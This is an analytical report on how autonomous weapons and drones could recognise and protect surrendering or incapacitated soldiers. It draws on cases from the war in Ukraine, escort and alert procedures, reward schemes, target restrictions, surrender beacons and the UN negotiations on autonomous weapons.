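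The United States had accepted a surrender to an aircraft 16 years before the Apache case. In the 1991 war, the US Navy flew Pioneer drones from the battleship *Missouri* to find targets for its 16-inch guns. When one flew low over Faylaka Island, near Kuwait City, to check bombardment damage, several Iraqi soldiers signalled that they wanted to surrender. Nobody was there to accept their surrender, but Coalition troops then landed on the island and took them prisoner.

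### People who surrender and later rejoin the fight

Sparrow raises a more difficult problem, which he credits to the Australian defence scientist Shane Dunn. Soldiers who know that a weapon cannot capture them might surrender to it simply to survive, while remaining able to fight later. If no troops were near enough to collect them, Sparrow thinks they would be within their rights to take up arms again after a reasonable time. Armies that expected this might come to suspect that every surrender to a machine was treacherous, which he says would be disastrous.

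A soldier who sincerely raises his hands, waits an hour and goes back to his unit because nobody came has not betrayed anyone's trust, but one who planned from the start to resume firing when the drone left has abused the rule. The two look the same from the air, and Sparrow does not say how long a reasonable time is. The attacker can reduce the uncertainty by telling the soldier what to do. For example, a recorded message could order him to wait at a certain place until a certain hour and tell him that he is free to leave unarmed if nobody has come by then.

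Killing everyone who might return to the fight would also be a crude remedy. If 30 of every 100 people who surrendered to drones later fought again, attacking all 100 would kill 70 who would not have fought again. A milder option is to order a soldier to walk away from his rifle and then destroy it, so that he at least has to find another. If he does fight again, he becomes a lawful target again.

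The army also gains from letting people surrender even when it cannot take them into custody. Sparrow notes that surrender saves lives on the winning side too, because the fighting ends sooner. A soldier who expects a drone to kill him even if he surrenders has good reason to keep shooting at it and at the infantry behind it.

### Following a drone into captivity

Jasutis and colleagues describe Ukraine's procedure for surrendering to a drone, which is the best-known one. A Russian soldier contacts the hotline of the "I Want to Live" project and receives instructions and coordinates. He goes to the place at the agreed time, waits until he sees the drone and raises his hands. The operator moves the drone up and down to show that they have seen him, then flies it slowly ahead of him until he meets Ukrainian soldiers. If he loses sight of the drone, he has to wait for another one. He has to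 be on time because the drone can stay in the air only briefly.

The project's spokesman said in January 2023 that the hotline had been receiving 200 to 300 calls a day since September. These calls, together with messages sent through other channels, amounted to more than 4,000 requests to surrender. The figures do not show how many callers went on to reach Ukrainian lines and surrender.

Because the procedure arranges the surrender in advance, the operator knows who is coming, where and when, and can easily interpret raised hands at that spot. An autonomous weapon searching the same area would lack this information unless somebody had loaded the meeting place and route into it beforehand. The drone's up-and-down movement is also worth copying, because a man who cannot tell whether it has registered his surrender may panic and run, which makes him look less like he is surrendering.

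The most famous surrender, near Bakhmut on 9 May 2023, was not arranged in advance. Ukrainian drones were dropping small explosives on a Russian conscript, Ruslan Anitin, in a trench. McCluskey, Dean and Voitovych report in *Ukrainians were ‘ready to eliminate’ Russian soldier before dramatic surrender, commander says* that the operators were about to open fire when he gave up. He threw his gun aside and appealed to the drone's camera. Colonel Pavlo Fedosenko, watching from a control centre, ordered his crews to "try to take him alive", according to DroneXL (2023), a drone news site relaying the Wall Street Journal's account.

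The crew then dropped a note telling Anitin to surrender and follow the drone. He did so while Russian troops fired at his back, according to a Ukrainian commander quoted by the state news agency Ukrinform (2023). The Wall Street Journal reported that when he reached a Ukrainian position, he dropped to his knees and took off his helmet and body armour, and that soldiers drove him to a detention facility. Software that recognised raised hands would have handled only the first few seconds of the surrender. People changed the mission from killing him to capturing him, thought of the note, and were waiting in the trench when he arrived.

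Russia has reported similar surrenders. In June 2026 a Russian platoon commander told the state news agency RIA Novosti that a trapped Ukrainian soldier, aged about 40, had raised his hands and that a Russian drone had accompanied him to Russian positions. The commander also said that drones regularly delivered leaflets calling on Ukrainians to lay down their arms. Nobody else appears to have confirmed the captors' account, but it describes the same method the Ukrainians use. A Ukrainian soldier would have good reason to hesitate before following such a drone, because the UN commission found that Russian forces had a policy of killing soldiers who surrendered.

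### Prisoners taken with ground robots

Ground robots can carry heavier weapons than small drones and stay in place for longer. Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade announced in July 2025 that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its ground robots and drones in an attack that involved no Ukrainian infantry. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky similarly claimed that unmanned systems alone had taken a Russian position. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) notes that he gave no date or place, so nobody could check the claim.

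A capture from the winter of 2026 is better documented, but it also rests on one participant's account. The commander of a robot platoon, call sign "Viter", told Ukraine's 24 Kanal that reconnaissance troops were searching a village when Russians fatally wounded one of them. The troops pulled back, and FPV drones, bomber drones and a robot with a heavy machine gun attacked for five to seven minutes. The Russians then shouted that they wanted to surrender, and the Ukrainians took four or five prisoners. The robot made it safer to fight, and Viter thinks its machine gun did much to break the Russians' will. But the reconnaissance troops were still close enough to talk to the Russians.

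The largest reported case is Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive in the north of the Donetsk region in September 2026. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports Ukraine's claim that robots dropped behind Russian lines and armoured carriers packed with explosives led to the capture of more than 250 soldiers. Operators controlled the robots remotely, according to *Ukraine-Krieg* (Walsroder Zeitung, 2026), which also describes a Ukrainian army video of dozens of prisoners walking through a wood in a long line but says the footage has not been independently verified.

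Lieutenant Colonel Petro Horbatenko, the corps' chief of staff, gave the robots less credit than the headlines did. In an interview for NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026), he attributed the surrenders to encirclement, exhaustion, hunger and thirst. He said whole units surrendered on their commanders' orders and came out in an organised way with their officers. The robots may well have helped to cut the Russians off. But a surrender negotiated through officers is much easier to handle than one soldier raising his hands to a machine, because one agreement covers everybody and both sides know when it starts.

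Attacks without any infantry are becoming more ambitious. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones defeated one such assault. If the robots had reached the trenches, any Russians who gave up would have had only machines to surrender to. An army planning this kind of assault should therefore decide beforehand who will collect the prisoners and by what route.

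### Marking the position and warning others

Once a weapon has held fire, it should record the time, the place, the number of people, which way they are moving and whether anyone looks wounded. A drone already has most of this information, so recording it is easier than getting it to everyone nearby who might shoot.

An alert that people are surrendering or incapacitated travels too slowly by word of mouth. If an operator calls a company commander, who calls the neighbouring unit, which calls its own drone crew, and each call takes a minute, the alert arrives after three minutes. An attack drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 3.6 kilometres in that time. The alert should therefore go straight to other weapons as an order not to fire on those people, and appear on commanders' screens at the same time. Mortar crews and riflemen without a screen still need a radio call.

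The shared record of strikes described earlier protects people who are mostly lying still, but a surrendering soldier usually has to walk. At one metre a second, he could be anywhere within 300 metres of his last reported position after five minutes. Protecting that whole circle would close 28 hectares to attack, and few commanders would accept this for one prisoner. If the drone guiding him stays with him and keeps reporting its own position, a protected zone with a radius of 50 metres is enough, and it covers less than one hectare.

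A drone overhead also makes a surrendering soldier easier to find for people who want to stop him. Horbatenko told NV that Russian forces try to kill their own soldiers when they see them surrendering, and that he would otherwise have taken more prisoners. An escort drone should therefore fly high or well to one side where it can, and its alerts need to be encrypted so that the soldier's own side cannot read his location.

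Alerts could also be misused, because a false report that some soldiers have surrendered would protect them while they moved or dug in. A weapon should accept alerts only from its own side. A person should be able to cancel an alert, but only after looking at current video of the people it protects.

### Instructions, escort and search

A loudspeaker or a dropped leaflet can give soldiers simple orders in their own language. Jasutis and colleagues advise captors to tell surrendering soldiers to put down their weapons before they start moving, then to approach slowly and not run. They add that a soldier has to follow reasonable orders, but captors may not order him into danger and then treat his refusal as a hostile act.

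An autonomous escort could easily break that last rule. Its software might plan the shortest route across a field that the surrendering soldier knows to be mined, and classify his refusal to move as resistance. A wounded man may be unable to walk, and another may not understand the recorded instructions. Failure to follow an instruction should therefore never switch the weapon back to attack. Only hostile conduct should do that, and a person should judge whether conduct is hostile whenever the communications link allows it.

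The walk into custody can be the most dangerous part of surrendering. Walking two kilometres at one metre a second takes 33 minutes, longer than many small drones can escort someone, so a second drone may have to take over halfway. The Washington Post reports that the zone along the front where drones make movement deadly has widened to between 18 and 24 miles. A soldier ten kilometres from the nearest Ukrainian infantry would have to walk for almost three hours. If each drone could escort him for 25 minutes, he would need seven.

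Suppose a person who has surrendered is walking into custody, and somebody has a 2% chance of killing him in each minute of the walk. He has about a 51% chance of surviving a two-kilometre walk and only a 3% chance of surviving ten kilometres. The 2% is invented, but the risk builds up with every minute in the open. Warnings that halved it to 1% would raise his chance of surviving two kilometres to 72%. Over ten kilometres he would still probably die, so the weapon should tell him to take cover and wait. If an escort procedure always ordered people to start walking, some of those the weapon had spared would be killed on the way.

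When a surrendering person reaches soldiers, they have to restrain and search him. During the battle for Mosul in 2017, Islamic State fighters pretended to surrender so they could carry out a mass suicide attack, and they refused when Iraqi forces told them to come forward in small groups. A ground robot could reduce the risk to soldiers by meeting each person first. Its operator could ask him to open his jacket and turn around while the soldiers stayed behind cover. But a camera will miss a grenade taped to his back under his shirt, so somebody eventually has to search him by hand.

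The US Marine Corps teaches its troops to search, tag, report, evacuate, segregate and safeguard prisoners. A drone's record helps with tagging and reporting because it contains the time and place of capture and footage of the surrender. Captors also have to move prisoners out of danger promptly. Jasutis and colleagues cite official commentary on the Third Geneva Convention, under which captors expose prisoners to danger unnecessarily if they leave them under fire when shelter is available.

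Ground robots may be most useful for getting wounded prisoners to treatment. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, Ukrainian robots carried out 25,143 missions in August 2026, mainly deliveries and evacuations of wounded soldiers. The same robots can collect wounded Russians if commanders are willing to risk the machines. A wounded soldier still has to get onto the robot, and he needs help if he is unconscious.

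### Points and cash for prisoners

Ukraine gives drone crews an incentive to capture soldiers rather than kill them. Under its Army of Drones Bonus scheme, units earn points by submitting videos of their successes, then spend the points on drones and other equipment. An analyst who checks the videos told the BBC in July 2025 (*Kill Russian soldiers, win points*) that capturing a soldier earned ten times as many points as killing one, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners.

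Later reports give the same ratio with higher numbers. Firstpost, citing the New York Times, lists 8 points for wounding a Russian soldier, 12 for killing him and 120 for capturing him with the help of a drone. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind the scheme, also gave 120 in a Guardian interview summarised by the Ukrainian agency UNN. Loughborough University's *How warfare has been ‘gamified’ in Ukraine* also reports that a capture earns ten times as many points as a kill.

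The government keeps changing the scheme, so the current values may differ. On 4 December, for example, the defence ministry announced that shooting down certain jet-powered drones would earn five times the usual points (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*). By May 2026 the government had classified the values, according to The Washington Post.

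With a kill worth 12 points and a capture worth 120, a crew that cared only about points would attempt a capture if it had more than a 10% chance of success. If escorting the prisoner took half an hour, in which the crew could otherwise earn another 24 points, it would need a 30% chance. A crew might often have that chance near friendly infantry, but almost never ten kilometres away. The points would therefore do least to encourage captures far from friendly infantry, where surrendering soldiers most need crews to have that incentive.

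The scheme can also discourage cooperation. A soldier complained to the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits. If only the unit that completes a capture receives the 120 points, a crew that passes a surrendering soldier on to a neighbouring unit gets none. It would be fairer to split the points among the crew that first held fire, the crews that escorted the prisoner and the troops who took him in, and this would also encourage crews to send alerts.

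Ukraine also introduced cash rewards in June 2026, about $2,200 for taking a prisoner and $330 for killing an enemy soldier. Soldiers who take a prisoner together divide the money (Kohanits, 2026, *Ukraine Launches Combat Bonuses of $2,200 for Captures*). Split equally, the reward would give four captors $550 each, but seven would get $314 each, slightly less than the reward for one kill. Captures usually require more people than kills, so dividing the reward weakens the incentive to take prisoners.

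A reward can do little in the last seconds of an attack, as one killing entered in the points scheme shows. In April 2026, a drone from Ukraine's Spartan Brigade flew at a Russian soldier in a field, who noticed it only when it had almost reached him. He threw his hands above his head and began to run, and the video cut out. A second drone filmed his motionless body, and the brigade submitted both videos. The Washington Post described the footage but could not independently verify it. The soldier may have been surrendering or only panicking. Either way, the operator had almost no time to turn the drone away, and a one-way drone could not have led the soldier to captivity.

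The review of the videos could become a safeguard. A unit needs at least two videos confirming its claim to earn points, and analysts in Kyiv already study the footage. They could refuse points for any strike on a person with raised hands or an obvious disabling wound, and refer the case to military investigators. This would not stop a crew determined to kill such people, but the army would not reward the crew for it. If engineers later used the same archive to train targeting software, the analysts' labels would also help keep unlawful strikes out of the training data.

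### What machines could do and what needs people

Many of the steps between holding fire and handing over a prisoner are simple enough to automate. The table shows a plausible way to divide them between machines and people, assuming the weapon has already recognised the surrender.

| Step | What a machine could do | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the position | Log the time, place, number of people and video | Correct mistaken entries |
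| Warn others | Send a hold-fire order to other weapons and alert commanders | Stop troops who have no link to the network |
| Give instructions | Play recordings, drop leaflets, move up and down to acknowledge a surrender | Answer questions and deal with confusion |
| Escort | Fly ahead at walking pace and hand over to another drone | Choose a safe route and change it under fire |
| Search | Film the person from several sides | Restrain him and check for hidden weapons |
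| Treat wounds | Deliver a tourniquet or water, carry someone who can climb aboard | Treat and lift people who cannot help themselves |
| Hand over | Supply the record of the surrender | Guard, feed and register the prisoner |

Marking and warning should come first in any design because they need no new robotics and help even if nobody collects the soldier. Automating the escort is harder than it looks in the videos. In the Bakhmut case, the people in charge had to improvise to keep their own side from shooting Anitin while the Russians fired at him.

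Under Article 41, a person who tries to escape loses protection, and an armed escort's software could misclassify a frightened man running from an explosion during the walk as an escaping prisoner. An autonomous escort should therefore carry no weapon, or have its weapon locked until a person releases it. Soldiers at the destination can deal with the few people who do change their minds about surrendering.

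A one-way munition can do very little for someone it has spared, because it will soon run out of power and have to come down somewhere. The most useful thing it can do is send an alert before it turns away, so that a reusable drone can take over. Armies that use one-way weapons against people should keep such a drone within reach. The cost of doing so is modest compared with that of a weapon that may have to abandon its attack anyway.

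### When no unit can come

Weapons that fly far behind the front will regularly find people whom nobody can take into custody. The weapon should still hold fire on anyone who is clearly surrendering, for the reasons Sparrow and the Harvard manual give. It should then send an alert and, if it has a loudspeaker, broadcast instructions for the soldier to leave his rifle, move away from it and take cover.

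A drone that can stay should keep watching a person who has surrendered, because its video helps other crews recognise him and would show whether he picks up a weapon. When its battery runs low, it should leave without attacking, even if he might escape. Otherwise, anyone who surrendered far from infantry could be killed a few minutes later, when the drone had to leave.

Once every drone has lost sight of a surrendering soldier, the protected zone around him would have to keep growing, so it cannot last forever. A commander could then end the zone and rely on the ordinary hold-fire rules if another weapon finds him, though this leaves him less protected than he was under escort. If he has gone back to his own lines and put on his equipment, no camera will distinguish him from the soldiers beside him, and he becomes a lawful target when he returns to the fight. If he is still waiting unarmed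 in a ditch, then before the next weapon arrives, it needs the record of his surrender, including his last known position and a picture.

When planning an attack, commanders can prevent some of these cases by choosing a collection point, assigning a drone to escort people who surrender, and arranging for infantry or a ground robot to be ready at a set time. If none of this is possible, they can limit the weapon to attacking vehicles and equipment, or use one whose operator can at least see who is surrendering. They should not treat the lack of an escort as permission to attack everyone the weapon finds.

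## Narrower target rules and machine-readable surrender signals

If a commander limits an autonomous weapon to attacking vehicles and equipment, its software does not have to judge whether a person is surrendering. Some proposals therefore narrow what the weapon may attack, so that people who have surrendered or collapsed rarely match the target profile. Others would give soldiers a surrender signal that a machine can read without interpreting their behaviour. Sparrow examined most of these ideas in 2015 and concluded that none of them avoids the problem of recognising surrender without severely restricting what the weapon can do.

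### Attacking only people who are firing

Under this rule, the weapon may strike a person only while he is shooting. Sparrow accepts the logic, since troops who are firing have clearly not surrendered. The rule also protects unconscious soldiers, who cannot signal. Unlike a hold-fire default, which depends on evidence that someone has left the fight, this rule requires evidence that he is still in it, so a man lying in a ditch is safe even if the camera shows almost nothing about his condition.

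People fire in bursts, so designers have to decide how long after a shot someone still counts as firing. If the window is ten seconds, a machine-gunner who fires every eight seconds remains a target throughout, but a man who stopped shooting nine seconds ago and has his hands up is still a target too. A two-second window protects that man sooner, but a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers only 40 metres in that time, so it would have to break off most attacks. The weapon could use the long window to keep tracking someone and the short one for a final check while it can still turn away. It would also need to identify who fired, because a muzzle flash may show only which trench the shot came from, and the gunner may share that trench with someone who has surrendered.

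Sparrow's main objection is military. Enemy troops would learn to stop firing whenever the weapon came within range. He considers this tactic entirely ethical, because hoping to escape a stronger enemy's attention is not feigning surrender. A weapon that stopped enemy fire just by circling overhead would be useful, but it could not attack troops who were advancing or holding an important position. The rule therefore suits a drone that covers infantry under fire much better than one that searches for targets behind the front.

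### Targeting weapons instead of their holders

In *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems* (2006), the US Navy engineer Canning proposed a different dividing line: "let the machines target other machines" and "let men target men". An armed robot would find and destroy weapons on its own, but an operator would take control whenever the mission was to kill a person. Canning's motive was partly cost, because keeping an operator for every armed machine to avoid killing someone by accident made large numbers of them too expensive.

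In Canning's scheme, the machine identifies a weapon and warns its owner that it is about to attack the weapon. It may then use non-lethal means to drive him away before destroying it. An enemy who keeps using his rifle risks death, but he can save his life by dropping it, which is a signal that needs little interpretation. Sparrow suggests that a machine could identify a soldier as a human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. A man who dropped his rifle and took two steps back would no longer match that description, but an unconscious man lying on his rifle would still match it.

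The rifle's owner also needs time to get clear. If the explosion is dangerous within 15 metres, a man running at 5 metres a second needs three seconds after he has understood the warning, while a wounded man crawling at 0.2 metres a second needs 75 seconds. The machine therefore has to keep tracking the person even though it is aiming at the rifle.

Canning cites existing systems such as Phalanx and the Patriot air defence missile, which attack "either the bow, or the arrow, but not the archer". He concedes that people may still die as a secondary consequence. That concession matters much more for rifles than for incoming missiles, because somebody is usually holding the rifle. Sparrow points out that even a low-energy strike on a tank's gun may kill the crew, and he doubts that Canning's gentler ideas, such as cutting up rifles with diamond-tipped saws, are practical. Canning's slides also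 propose that a machine under fire may "kill the source", which would allow attacks on people, though only on those who are shooting.

Canning quotes a US Air Force lawyer who says that in many situations it makes no legal difference whether an attacker targets the gun or the person holding it. That is true while the person is fighting. Once he surrenders, he is protected, but the rifle at his feet may still be a lawful target. An army could claim that it aimed at the rifle and killed him incidentally, and the Protocol's proportionality rule would not cover his death because it counts only harm to civilians. A rule based on Canning's idea should therefore also forbid striking a weapon when the blast would probably hit someone who is hors de combat.

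A 2012 US Department of Defense directive set a similar limit for some defensive weapons. It allowed supervised autonomous weapons to protect bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The ICRC (2026) would go further and restrict all autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature".

The strictest target rule would let autonomous weapons attack only uncrewed machines, which have no right to surrender. Sparrow thought that this would leave little reason to build such weapons, and that robotic tanks might be hard to tell from crewed ones. The first objection has weakened since 2015 because Ukraine and Russia now use so many drones and ground robots that destroying them is a major task. But distinguishing targets has become a more serious problem, since Ukrainian ground robots evacuate wounded soldiers and a vehicle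 without a driver may therefore be carrying someone who is hors de combat.

### Less-lethal force

Arming the system with a less-lethal weapon would make its mistakes less serious. In the earlier example, the detector missed 4 of 20 protected people. If the weapon killed one in fifty of the people it hit, those four mistakes would cause 0.08 deaths on average.

Sparrow prefers the term "sub-lethal", because rubber bullets can hit people in the eye or temple, gas can suffocate asthmatics, and microwave weapons can burn anyone who cannot move away. He holds that soldiers who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked even with such weapons, as long as they follow reasonable orders. The Chemical Weapons Convention also forbids riot-control gas as a method of warfare, and a protocol to the CCW bans lasers designed to blind.

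The military drawback is that most people hit could soon fight again unless troops were close enough to disarm them. An army might be tempted to stun soldiers and then kill them, but anyone the first strike knocks unconscious is hors de combat and may not lawfully be attacked.

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive would require senior review of an autonomous weapon that selected people and drove them back with a heat beam, even though such a weapon is less-lethal.

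### Restricting weapons to particular kinds of warfare

Sparrow considers this the most promising policy option, because surrender is much easier to recognise in some kinds of warfare than in others. The middle column of the table follows his account.

| Target | How people surrender | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | The crew turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and stand on or beside the tank | A wounded crew may be unable to climb out |
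| Submarines | The crew use an underwater telephone, or surface, fly a white flag and go on deck or into boats | A damaged submarine may be unable to surface |
| Warships | The crew use flags and lights | Smoke or a power failure may hide them |
| Aircraft in air-to-air combat | There is no widely agreed method | The Protocol protects anyone who parachutes from an aircraft in distress |
| Infantry and irregular fighters in cities or jungle | Gestures vary with the setting | The weapon has to interpret behaviour |

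A reversed turret is large, and a crew is unlikely to open every hatch and stand on the tank by accident. Software has a reasonable chance of recognising this combination, although Sparrow admits that a crew could fake it. He considers the problem practically non-existent for aircraft because they have no surrender signal to miss. He cites the American CAPTOR mine as a weapon that already worked within such limits. It released a torpedo only at submerged submarines, so there was very little risk of hitting anyone who had surrendered.

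Drones have made it more dangerous for a tank crew to signal surrender. Another drone can easily drop a grenade through an open hatch, and a crew standing beside the tank has no armour. The weapon also has to avoid destroying the tank, since that would kill the people next to it. Just Security describes a swarm launched at a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones reach them, and by then one crew might be fighting while another stands on its turret. Each drone would therefore have to check the particular tank it had found for signs of surrender.

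This approach rules out attacks on infantry, whose surrender is hardest to recognize. It would protect the soldier at the edge of the wood, because the weapon could not select him as a target. But a state that accepted the restriction could no longer use autonomous weapons to target individual people, which is what many armies want them for.

### Surrender beacons and standard markers

A standard surrender signal is meant for cases that domain restrictions don't cover. The Group of 10, a group of states, argued in a 2021 statement that recognising surrender from body language requires "complex understanding of cultural nuances" (quoted in *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, 2023). A beacon replaces body language with a code that means the same thing everywhere.

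Sparrow imagines devices that send an internationally agreed surrender signal on an agreed frequency. When a soldier switches his on, any weapon that receives the signal has to work out who sent it and hold fire on him. Matching the signal to its sender is easy for a lone ship but difficult for a soldier in a trench with others. If the device's position is wrong by 20 metres, the weapon may attack him and spare his comrades, who are still shooting.

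A beacon could save a little time. In the earlier example of 100 soldiers who surrender in the last ten seconds before impact, onboard software had time to save 81. If the software reads a code in 0.1 seconds, instead of the 0.5 allowed for recognising a gesture, it has time to save 85. But if each soldier needs two seconds longer to find the device and press the button than to raise his hands, the number saved falls to 65.

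Jamming is less of a problem for a beacon than for the operator's link, because the drone is close to the soldier. Radio power falls with the square of the distance in open air, so the signal from a one-watt beacon 50 metres from the drone is as strong at the drone's antenna as the signal from a 1,600-watt jammer two kilometres away. A small jammer in the same trench could still drown out the beacon.

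Markers that send no radio signal are simpler. A soldier could unfold a cloth printed with a coarse pattern, or one that reflects heat in a pattern a thermal camera can read. If a camera has 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view and needs 24 pixels across a one-metre cloth to read it, it could do so from about 70 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would have 3.5 seconds from that point, which is enough for the software to turn it away, but at 50 metres a second it would have only 1.4 seconds, which is too little. Sound is less suitable because the drone's own propellers may drown it out.

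### HF SIGNAL 01

The most specific public proposal comes from the Human Flag Association, a small advocacy group in Bellinzona, Switzerland. Human Flag's *HF SIGNAL 01* (2025) combines three channels:

- a white flag or a white LED that blinks seven times a second
- a continuous "audio" tone at 144 megahertz for seven seconds
- an encrypted data packet with the person's coordinates, the time and the status "surrendered"

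The specification is not ready for engineers to build from. A frequency of 144 megahertz is in the radio range, thousands of times too high for anyone to hear. If a weapon waited for the full seven-second tone before turning away, only 16 of the 100 soldiers in the example would signal in time. Every enemy weapon has to be able to read a surrender message, but encryption hides a message from anyone without the key, and the specification does not explain who would hand out the keys. A Human Flag web page adds thermal cues, which the specification does not define.

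Another obstacle is that armies need a formal agreement with the association to use the signal, and must accept technical verification and, in some cases, remote monitoring or inspection. Few armies would let a private group monitor their weapons. The group's statements also conflict. Its older Human Flag homepage calls implementing the signal a duty under the law of war, but the specification describes it as "not a legal rule". The current homepage presents it as an open protocol for civilians, whom the law already protects without any surrender. There is no public sign that anyone has tested the signal on a drone or that any army has adopted it.

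The association's founder, Nardacci, makes a more careful case in *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems* (2026). He argues that the ability to recognise surrender helps armies comply with existing law, so leaving it out when it is technically achievable deserves legal scrutiny. He endorses no particular design and admits that enemies could fake gestures or inject false signals. He wants buyers to document why they excluded the capability and to have independent testers include surrenders and fake signals in trials. He also requires a safeguard to work within the weapon's decision time, which a seven-second tone would often exceed.

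UNODA lists a working paper from the association among the documents of the UN expert group's 2026 session. Nardacci wrote a second paper that May, *Mediated Compliance*, and it is unclear whether either paper is the one the group received. The listing does not show that any state supports the signal.

### The Red Cross digital emblem

The ICRC has spent years on the related problem of how to show hackers that a computer system is protected. Hospitals and aid organisations mark their buildings and vehicles with a red cross, red crescent or red crystal, but hackers cannot see these signs. Its digital emblem would mark the computers and networks of protected medical and humanitarian organisations so that an attacker's software could recognise them.

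Under ADEM, a design from researchers at ETH Zurich, attackers must be able to check that an emblem is genuine, others must be able to hold the issuer of a false one accountable, and attackers must be able to look for an emblem without revealing themselves. The last requirement also matters for surrender beacons. A drone that had to send a radio query to find out whether a soldier had surrendered would give away its position, so the beacon has to broadcast while the drone only listens.

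Authentication would achieve less for surrender than for hospitals. A government can vouch in advance that a server belongs to a hospital, and this usually stays true for years. A digital signature could prove that a soldier's surrender device was genuine and had not been copied, but nobody can vouch in advance that he will be sincere when he uses it, so he could still fake a surrender.

Uptake has been slow even with the ICRC's backing. The project began in 2020, and five years later engineers were still working towards a technical standard. Unlike hospitals, which have a reason to want the mark, armies have little reason to give their soldiers a device for surrendering. Marking also helps only against attackers who respect it, and drones in Ukraine have hit clearly marked ambulances.

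### People without a beacon

The law does not require a person to use a device to surrender. *Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* derives a three-part test from state practice. The person must do something that clearly shows he no longer intends to fight, the enemy must reasonably be able to discern this in the circumstances, and the person must submit unconditionally to his captor. Raising his hands can satisfy the first part.

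If surrender beacons became normal, an army could argue that its weapons could not reasonably be expected to detect any other sign of surrender. Sparrow thinks beacons would solve the recognition problem only if states agreed that units remain lawful targets until they switch their beacons on. Without that agreement, the weapon would still have to recognize every ordinary gesture of surrender. He calls such an agreement disastrous for soldiers whose beacons are lost or broken.

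Sparrow nevertheless regards the question as open. The ban on denying quarter counts against a weapon that attacks people whom any human observer would recognize as surrendering. But no policy can guarantee that every attempt to surrender succeeds, and one could argue that designers have done enough if everyone is supposed to carry a beacon and the weapon holds fire when one signals surrender. That argument is weak where the army can easily foresee who will lack beacons, because it then knows before launch whom its weapon will fail to spare.

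Supporters can reply that a beacon should only add to the existing signs. A weapon would hold fire for a beacon or for raised hands, and the lack of a beacon would not prove that someone was still fighting. The Protocol's annex is a good precedent. It provides for flashing blue lights and radio signals on medical aircraft, but states that its rules on identification do not in themselves create the right to protection.

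The additive rule is harder to implement in software than to write down. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 20 of them protected, the weapon held fire on everyone its detector flagged, because a flagged person had a 14% chance of being protected. Suppose 18 of the 20 switch on beacons. The detector catches 80% of protected people, so it flags an average of 1.6 of the two without beacons, along with the same 98 lawful targets. A flagged person without a beacon then has only a 1.6% chance of being protected. This is below the 4.8% threshold, so the weapon attacks that person.

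| Rule | Protected people struck, out of 20 | Needless holds |
|---|---|---|
| No beacons | 4 | 98 |
| Beacons, and software counts their absence as evidence | 2 | 0 |
| Beacons, and their absence counts for nothing | 0.4 | 98 |

In the middle row, every protected person without a beacon dies, including those the weapon would have spared before beacons existed. An army would still see this row as progress because it halves the wrongful strikes and ends the needless holds. Developers would have to prevent the software from treating a missing beacon as evidence of hostility, and testers would have to check this using people who raise their hands and carry no device.

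### Cost, irregular fighters and detection

Money is probably not the main obstacle for a large army. At an assumed $40 each, beacons for 500,000 soldiers would cost $20 million, plus batteries and replacements. Sparrow thinks it is plausible to fit beacons to aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles, where one device can serve a whole crew, but that expecting every infantry unit to carry one is a stretch. He thinks it wildly implausible that militias and insurgents could equip their members. Beacons would therefore work best between two regular armies that had agreed on a standard before the war.

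An unconscious soldier cannot press a button to switch on the beacon. A sensor on his body could switch it on when he collapsed, but it might also do so when he dived for cover. The beacon would broadcast a wounded man's position to an enemy who may choose to kill him, as the documented strikes in Ukraine show.

The soldier's own side may be just as dangerous. Russian troops reportedly try to kill comrades they see surrendering, and their direction-finding equipment could locate a radio beacon even if they could not read its message. If the encryption failed, the coordinates in HF SIGNAL 01's packet would make the soldier easier to find. Human Flag has offered an Android app, and a commander who found it on a soldier's phone might treat it as proof that the soldier planned to desert. An infrared light pointed at the drone would be harder for people behind the soldier to notice, and a folded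 cloth would give off no signal until he opened it.

The attacking army could avoid some of these problems by supplying the beacons itself. Ukrainian and Russian drones already drop leaflets that call on soldiers to surrender, and they could drop a cheap transmitter or a printed cloth with them. This would reach irregular fighters, need no cooperation from the enemy's government and let the attacker's weapons recognise codes the attacker had issued. Enemy troops would collect some of the devices to shield positions they were still defending, so each code would have to expire within hours, and a person would have to be able to check current video and cancel it. The soldier at the edge of the wood could still signal surrender only by showing his empty hands, because he has had no leaflet and hears the drone only seconds before it arrives.

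## Safeguards in UN expert group texts and national positions

From 2024 to 2026, states negotiated a text on autonomous weapons that covers some of the safeguards for surrendering and wounded people, including limits on time and area and a way to deactivate the weapon. But the December 2025 version mentions neither surrender nor people who are hors de combat, so a soldier surrendering to an autonomous weapon would have to rely on a general duty to obey the law of war.

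The negotiations took place in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts. Its mandate, reproduced by the United Nations (2025), was to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The CCW has 128 parties, and under the consensus rule any one of them can block a sentence. The wording therefore had to be acceptable both to states that want to ban some autonomous weapons and to states that want no new law.

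### From the first draft to the final report

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, issued the first "rolling text" in July 2024 and revised it during the talks. Article 36, in its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), welcomed the text for bringing together points that many states had long accepted. Much of the early work went into defining an autonomous weapon. The chair revised that part three times in August 2024 alone, according to *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024), an archive kept by the disarmament organisation Reaching Critical Will.

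The 12 May 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's rolling text restricted autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). These include tanks, military radars and warships. Under the 18 December version, *Rolling text* (2025), states should restrict the weapons to "military objects", which the ICRC treats as the same limit.

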